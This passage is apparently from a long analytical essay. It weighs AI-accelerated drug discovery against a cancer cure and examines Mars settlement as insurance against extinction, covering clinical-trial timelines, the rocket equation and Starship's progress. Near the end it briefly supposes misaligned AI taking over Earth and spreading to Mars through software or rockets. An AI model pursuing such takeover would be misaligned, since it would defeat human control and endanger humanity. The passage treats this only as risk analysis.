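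*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, points out that people often overlook what is in front of them. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but as far as anyone knows, nobody flew in one until 1783. Existing data may contain similar missed opportunities. The reply also lists four ways to speed up experiments: running each one faster, making them more efficient, running many at once, and choosing the most useful ones. A better researcher might need only ten experiments to learn what others learn from a thousand.

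These methods work better at some stages of research than at others. A laboratory can test thousands of molecules at once, and doctors can treat a thousand patients at once, but they still need five years to measure how many patients survive for five years. They can shorten that wait if an early sign, such as a change in the blood, reliably predicts survival. As Kelly would say, researchers need years to establish that the sign is reliable, but they need to do so only once and can then use it to test many drugs. The same is true of a good simulation. Kelly's objection is therefore strong against a cure within days, but much weaker against much faster progress over a couple of decades.

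### Amodei's five limits

Amodei, who has a background in biology, accepts much of Kelly's reasoning but expects far more from AI. When he asks about the marginal returns to intelligence, he means how much being cleverer helps with a given task, and over what period. Amodei lists five things that can limit those returns:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.
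- **A lack of data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people slow many things down.
- **The laws of physics.** No amount of intelligence will make a signal travel faster than light.

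He thinks intelligence can gradually find ways around most of these limits, for example by inventing laboratory tests that replace experiments on animals. He forecasts that AI better than Nobel laureates in most fields, running in millions of copies, would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts it could bring a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to be done in sequence.

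Amodei's main argument is that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. He thinks better researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

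The CRISPR example only partly supports his argument. Researchers turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool in 2012, but regulators took another 11 years to approve the first treatment based on it. A discovery can also easily seem overdue in hindsight, because nobody keeps a list of the equally promising ideas that failed.

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Statistics supports this, since the number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to one divided by the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well therefore needs about a quarter as many patients. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that recruiting patients took 16.3 months on average in 2025. At the same pace, recruiting a quarter as many would take about four months.

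His other example is the Covid vaccines, which regulators authorised after about nine months. But the virus was spreading so quickly that researchers soon had enough infections to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. A trial of a drug to prevent cancer might have to wait many years for enough people to fall ill.

Amodei thinks AI could reduce cancer deaths and new cases by 95 per cent or more, although he calls cancer "extremely varied and adaptive" and expects some rare types to persist. He notes that death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. At that rate, they would fall by 64 per cent in 50 years and 87 per cent in 100, and a 95 per cent reduction would take about 148 years. Part of the past fall came from people smoking less, which better laboratory science would not repeat. His forecast therefore requires more than a compressed version of the existing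 trend.

### A drug's timetable

The length of each stage of drug development shows how much time better thinking could save. Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, phase II trials test whether it seems to work, and phase III trials test it on many more patients, usually against an existing treatment or a placebo. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives the average length of each phase between 2011 and 2020. The best available figure for the work before trials is from *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups*, which found a median of 5.1 years between a company's first funding and its first trial.

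| Stage | Years now | If discovery took no time | If trials also took half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and laboratory work | 5.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Phase I | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.15 |
| Phase II | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Phase III | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.65 |
| Approval | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| **Total** | **15.6** | **10.5** | **5.9** |

Instant discovery would save only a third of the time. The 5.1-year figure for discovery comes from nine companies, whose experience varied widely, and it leaves out earlier work in universities. If discovery takes 15 years, making it instant would save well over half the time. But patients would still wait more than ten years for trials and approval, which limit the pace much as physical work limits output in Kording and Marinescu's model.

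Some of those ten years are not biologically necessary. Applied Clinical Trials reports that the time from the first trial to the end of the process fell from 9.7 years in 2023 to 8.9 in 2024, then rose to 10 in 2025. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) attributes part of the rise to the gaps between trials, which grew by three months. Companies spend these gaps making decisions and preparing for the next trial, so better planning could shorten them.

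AI could also help by choosing better drugs to test, which would not shorten any trial. A drug reaches patients only if it passes every stage, so its chance of approval is

$$P=p_{\text{I}}\times p_{\text{II}}\times p_{\text{III}}\times p_{\text{approval}}.$$

*Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* cites an analysis of more than 7,000 drug programmes between 2006 and 2015, in which $P$ was 9.6 per cent. Only 30.7 per cent of drugs passed Phase II, the lowest rate of any stage. If better candidates doubled that rate and nothing else changed, $P$ would double to 19.2 per cent. A company testing ten unrelated drugs would then have an 88 per cent chance of at least one approval, up from 64 per cent.

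If researchers could choose perfectly which drugs to test in trials, every one would succeed, and the same number of candidates would produce about ten times as many medicines, which matches the tenfold acceleration Amodei expects. Each medicine would also cost much less to develop, since failures account for about three-quarters of the cost of developing a drug, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. But the first of these medicines would still take over ten years to arrive. Kelly is mostly talking about how long one discovery takes to reach patients, while Amodei is mostly talking about how many discoveries arrive each year. Amodei's forecast of a century of progress by 2036 needs both to improve, because ten times as many medicines after 2040 would come too late.

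Better tools may not be enough to cure cancer. The same review reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold over six decades, even though computers, gene sequencing and laboratory robots improved enormously over that time. The tools may still have helped, because regulators also became stricter and new drugs had to compete with effective older ones.

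### Medicines designed with AI

The first results from drugs developed with AI are consistent with this. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares small companies' AI-assisted drugs with similar drugs developed without AI. In the latest three years, 75 per cent of the AI-assisted drugs passed phase I, a substantially higher rate than for the others. In phase II, the two groups did about equally well. Too few had finished phase III for a comparison.

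Most of these companies used AI to design a molecule that acts on a part of the body already known to matter in a disease, which may explain the pattern. AI seems to help chemists make molecules that people can safely take, but phase II trials test whether acting on that part of the body helps the patient, and a better molecule won't help if the theory of the disease is wrong. The improvement in phase I is still useful. If it raised the success rate from 60 to 75 per cent and later rates stayed the same, a quarter more drugs would reach patients. But the sample is small, and Roland finds no improvement across the industry.

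Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a more ambitious example because AI helped to choose the biological target as well as the molecule. In a 12-week phase II trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is promising but uncertain because each group was small. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, succeeded in phase III trials in late 2025. Its designers relied heavily on software that simulates the physics of molecules, so whether it counts as an AI-designed drug depends on the definition.

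### Choosing between a cure and AI

A cure for cancer would have a very large value with a fairly clear upper limit. AI has a much less certain value, which might include the cure. Suppose the cure is worth $V$ today, and AI has a probability $p$ of producing it after $d$ years. If $r$ is the interest rate and $W$ is the average value of everything else AI does, including harm, AI is worth more than the cure when

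$$\frac{pV}{(1+r)^{d}}+W>V.$$

The first term is about $18 trillion if we use Murphy and Topel's $50 trillion and assume an even chance of success, a ten-year delay and 3.5 per cent interest. AI's other effects would then have to be worth more than $32 trillion on average. By Murphy and Topel's figures, a 56 per cent fall in American deaths from cardiovascular disease would be worth about that much. An AI that could cure cancer could probably do a lot for heart disease too, so AI could easily be worth more than the cure if its harms were small.

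No certain cure is available today, so the practical choice is between extra money for AI and extra money for cancer research. Cancer research can be worthwhile even if it seldom succeeds. On Murphy and Topel's estimates, spending another $100 billion on it breaks even if it has a one in five chance of reducing cancer deaths by 1 per cent. Some of the best uses of that money may involve AI.

The harms could decide the comparison. By Gandjour's figures, the average German has 39.1 years left to live, and a cure for cancer would raise this to 41.8. A failed cancer drug can harm only the people who take it, but if the technology that produced the cure also had a 6.4 per cent chance of killing everyone immediately, the expected number of years would fall back to 39.1. Counting people not yet born would make the acceptable risk smaller. Informed people find the risk plausible, since the experts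 in the LEAP survey gave an 11 per cent chance to a level of AI that Silver expects to be either extremely good or extremely bad.

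## Travel to Mars and settlement there

If a 6.4 per cent chance of killing everyone would cancel out a cure for cancer, a technology that made extinction less likely could matter more than the cure. Supporters of settling Mars think a settlement would do this, but it would have to be able to survive without Earth. A visit, like the one on Yudkowsky's list of feats, would protect nobody, because visitors depend on supplies from home. Because interplanetary travel could make a self-sufficient settlement possible, it probably has the best claim of any physical technology to matter in the very long run.

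### Two homes instead of one

Elon Musk founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002 and has long wanted to send millions of people to Mars. SpaceX calls settlement "species-level redundancy" in its share prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and says it does not want humans to share the fate of the dinosaurs. If an asteroid killed everyone on Earth, people on Mars could survive and perhaps return one day.

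Suppose that in a given century each planet has a probability $q$ of losing its whole population to some local cause, and that a disaster reaching both planets has a probability $c$. The chance of extinction is then

$$c+(1-c)\,q^2.$$

If the chance $q$ of a disaster wiping out everyone on a given planet is 1 per cent, and nothing threatens both planets, a second home cuts the chance of extinction from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. If there is also a half per cent chance $c$ of a disaster that wipes out people on every planet, the chance of extinction with two planets is about 1 in 200, and a third or fourth planet would hardly reduce it.

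The philosopher Toby Ord makes this objection in *The Precipice* (2020). *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes his view that war, disease and tyranny on one planet make the same problems somewhat more likely on others. He thinks a few risks, including AI with goals that conflict with ours, are "almost completely correlated" across planets. Ord also estimated the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects) within a century. His figures are educated guesses, and the last column of the table below is a rough judgement about each danger.

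| Danger | Ord's estimate for the century | Would a self-sufficient Mars escape? |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | Yes |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Probably, unless the war spread |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Probably |
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Probably not |

The dangers that a Mars settlement might escape add up to a risk of about 3.5 per cent, compared with Ord's total of one in six for all dangers. Almost all of that comes from engineered pandemics, and almost none from asteroids. The six-month journey would help against a pandemic, because most infections would become apparent before the ship landed, but it would not stop someone from deliberately taking a virus to Mars.

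### Living without Earth

The biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith argue in *A City on Mars* (2023) that a self-sufficient settlement is very far off. The air pressure on Mars is less than 1 per cent of Earth's, and the soil contains perchlorates, salts that stop the thyroid from taking up iodine. Gravity is 38 per cent of Earth's, and nobody knows whether a child could develop normally in it. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a huge greenhouse in Arizona, for two years. Oxygen fell from 21 to about 14 per cent of the air, and the managers had to pump in more.

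Recycling air and growing food would not be enough either. If the settlement's air system needed a computer chip that only factories on Earth could make, the settlers would survive the loss of everyone on Earth only until their spare chips ran out. Even a city of a million people could have this problem, since much larger countries import their chips.

As insurance, a Mars settlement also has to be compared with the best alternative. *Should we colonize space to mitigate x-risk?* (Nick D. and Rob S., 2019) considers sealed shelters on Earth and concludes that they would protect people about as well against most of these dangers, at lower cost and with less risk of breaking down. Mars would be safer in an asteroid strike. It would also be harder to abandon, whereas a government could close a shelter to save money. Still, a Mars settlement offers much less extra protection when compared with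 a good shelter than when compared with nothing.

### Could expansion make things worse?

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that expansion into space would create new dangers. Anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. On Ord's figures, a deflection system would do more harm than good if the chance of someone using it to destroy humanity were above just one in a million per century. But governments might build such a system without settling Mars, so settlement accounts for only part of this risk. Deudney also expects settlements to become rivals of Earth, with weapons that could devastate a planet.

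The philosopher Torres has likewise predicted that scattered settlements would live in constant fear of one another, with no authority strong enough to keep the peace. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls this picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and warns that such arguments could delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. Its title is right in the very long run, because the brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years, but that leaves plenty of time to work out how to keep the peace before settling space.

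Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), explains why a delay matters so little. He begins with an argument for haste. The reachable universe could support an enormous number of happy lives, so every year of delay in settling it loses a great many of them. But if $P$ is the probability that people ever settle it, $T$ is how long the settlements could last and $d$ is the delay, the expected value is proportional to

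$$P\,(T-d).$$

If $T$ is a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses only 1 per cent of the value. A standard utilitarian, who wants as much total happiness as possible, should therefore accept that delay to make success slightly more likely. Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed.

His argument could still support settling Mars soon. If a settlement removed a risk of 3.5 per cent per century, each decade without it would expose humanity to a risk of about 0.35 per cent. Avoiding that risk would be worth millions of years of delay on Bostrom's reckoning. The case for going soon therefore depends on whether the same money and talent could reduce risk more in some other way.

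The philosopher Ian Stoner objects to settlement for a different reason. He argues that people have a duty not to damage objects of scientific interest unless they have no adequate alternative, and that settlers would damage Mars. For example, microbes from their bodies could destroy evidence of native life. Gottlieb's *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019) takes no position on whether this duty exists, but argues that other considerations would make it permissible to override it. This defence is reasonable if a settlement would greatly reduce the risk of extinction, but weaker if shelters would reduce it nearly as much. It would also take a stronger argument to show that people ought to settle Mars than to show that they may.

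### The rocket equation

A rocket needs fuel to lift its cargo, and more fuel to lift that fuel. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the result in 1903:

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1}=e^{\Delta v/v_e}.$$

Here $m_0$ is the rocket's mass before the burn, $m_1$ is its mass afterwards, $\Delta v$ is the change in speed, and $v_e$ is the speed of the exhaust. Reaching orbit takes a $\Delta v$ of about 9.4 kilometres a second, including the speed lost to gravity and air resistance. A methane engine expels exhaust at about 3.7 kilometres a second. The mass ratio $m_0/m_1$ is then about 12.7, so propellant (the fuel and the oxygen to burn it) makes up 92 per cent of the rocket's mass on the launch pad.

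No amount of intelligence can change this equation. Engineers can raise the exhaust speed, but even hydrogen engines reach only about 4.5 kilometres a second, which gives a ratio of 8. They have gained much more by changing how they use rockets.

A rocket can carry more cargo to orbit if it drops empty tanks and engines during the climb. A 1,000-tonne methane rocket whose tanks and engines weigh 8 per cent as much as its propellant can put about 5 tonnes of cargo into orbit as a single stage. If it is split into two stages that each supply half the speed, it can carry about 50 tonnes.

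A rocket can also refuel in orbit. Leaving orbit for Mars takes roughly another 3.6 kilometres a second, so a rocket that did the whole trip on one load of propellant would need a mass ratio of about 34. With refuelling, the ratio is 12.7 for the climb to orbit and 2.65 for the departure. These multiply to about 34, so refuelling saves no propellant, but it divides the work among several rockets of a practical size.

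Reuse saves money rather than mass. The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* reports that Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, costs about $90 million to build. If it carries 100 tonnes and flies $n$ times, the construction cost per kilogram is

$$\frac{\$90{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000\,n}=\frac{\$900}{n}.$$

That comes to $900 for a single flight and $9 if the rocket flies 100 times, excluding propellant, repairs and staff. Intelligence can therefore greatly lower the price of reaching Mars without altering the physics. But Tsiolkovsky had the equation 54 years before anyone launched a satellite, and SpaceX did not land a booster from an orbital flight until 2015. Engineers needed better materials, large budgets and many test flights as well as ideas.

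### Starship in late 2026

According to SpaceX, which cites NASA's figures, launches historically cost an average of $18,500 per kilogram, and the first Falcon 9 rocket reduced this to about $2,700 in 2010. The company wants Starship to cut the historical average by at least 99 per cent, to $185 or less. The Next Web gives a more ambitious target of $10 to $100, which assumes 100 flights per vehicle.

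Starship is a long way from being ready for missions to Mars. It reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026 and released a group of communications satellites, but SpaceX ended the flight early for safety (AP, *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time*, 2026). Starship still has to demonstrate major capabilities before it can complete missions to the Moon or Mars (Jones, *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, 2026).

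One of these is refuelling. In June, NASA (2026) said that no two spacecraft had yet transferred very cold propellant in orbit, and called it "one of the toughest engineering challenges in spaceflight". *SpaceX Starship Will Need To Re-Fuel 22 Times In Space* (Werner, 2026) puts the number of refuellings for one trip to the Moon at 22. If each tanker delivered 100 tonnes, launching that propellant would cost about $5.9 billion at Falcon 9's price per kilogram and $220 million at $100 per kilogram. Whether one Moon trip, let alone a fleet bound for Mars, is affordable depends mostly on reusing the rockets.

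Musk's timetable has slipped. In May 2025 he planned to send the first Starships to Mars in 2026 and 500 landers in 2033, each with 300 tonnes of cargo, according to The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania*. Those landers would have carried 150,000 tonnes, about 20 times as much as SpaceX had put into orbit by March 2026.

In February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX would put the Moon ahead of Mars. *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026) gives his reasons. He thinks a city on the Moon could take less than 10 years and one on Mars more than 20. Ships can leave for the Moon every 10 days, but for Mars only every 26 months, when the planets line up. Engineers would get about 79 chances to try something on the Moon for every chance on Mars. Kelly's objection to "thinkism" applies here, since a cleverer engineer still has to wait for the planets to line up, but good simulations would reduce the number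 of attempts needed.

By December Musk hoped to land Starship on the Moon in late 2028 and, without a crew, on Mars in five or six years (Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026)). The Moon may be quicker to reach but worse as insurance against a catastrophe on Earth, because a base that depends on Earth cannot survive long without it. Robert Zubrin, a long-standing advocate of settling Mars, says the Moon lacks the resources for a self-sustaining city, and Musk accepts that fuel is relatively scarce there.

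Musk will receive a billion extra shares only if SpaceX's market value reaches $7.5 trillion and a million people live permanently on Mars, according to Fortune (2026). Moving a million people there in 20 years would take nine launch opportunities. With 100 passengers on each ship, about 1,100 ships would have to leave at each opportunity. If each ship needed only ten refuellings, tankers would have to take off about 14 times a day. SpaceX had completed around 650 orbital launches by March 2026.

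### Rockets for AI and AI for rockets

SpaceX acquired Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. Scientific American put the companies' combined value at a reported $1.25 trillion and described a plan to use up to a million satellites as data centres. Satellites in the right orbit get sunlight almost all the time, so they could supply AI with power that is hard to get on the ground.

The company's investment has moved towards AI as well. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $7.7 billion on buildings and equipment for AI and $1.1 billion for its space division. The gap is partly due to accounting, because SpaceX counts the $930 million it spent developing Starship that quarter as research. Investors evidently expect AI to earn more, which is some evidence for the leverage claim. But profit is a poor measure of what would help humanity survive.

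Cheap rockets could help AI if data centres in orbit prove cheaper than those on the ground. SpaceX's *Starmind* page lists the planned satellites' output as 70 kilowatts per ton. At that rate, each gigawatt would take about 143 Starship flights, and Musk has talked of launching 100 to 200 gigawatts a year. SpaceX warns investors that its plans for computing in orbit and industry on other worlds "may not achieve commercial viability", as quoted in Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities*. AI developers can also keep building on Earth, so they do not depend on rockets the way settlers do.

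AI would probably help people settle Mars more than settling Mars would advance AI. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so nobody on Earth could steer a digger on Mars around a rock in real time. Robots that could make their own decisions might build shelters and make fuel before any people arrived. AI might also design lighter tanks or more reliable air systems. But even with AI, people would not know whether a child born in low gravity would grow up healthy until somebody had gathered the evidence, which could take decades.

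Relying on AI in this way would make Mars a worse refuge from it. *Space settlement and the time of perils* suggests that misaligned AI is less likely to spread to Mars than Ord thinks, because it would need a receiver there as well as a sender on Earth. Settlers could in principle refuse all software from Earth. But a settlement whose air, water and power depend on computers would have many possible receivers, and the dangerous system might already be running there. An AI that had taken over Earth, as happens at the top of Silver's scale, could also use Earth's rockets to reach Mars.

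By Ord's estimates, making misaligned AI about a third less likely would improve humanity's chance of surviving this century as much as a perfect, already running Mars settlement would. Reducing that risk would also protect the billions of people who stayed on Earth.
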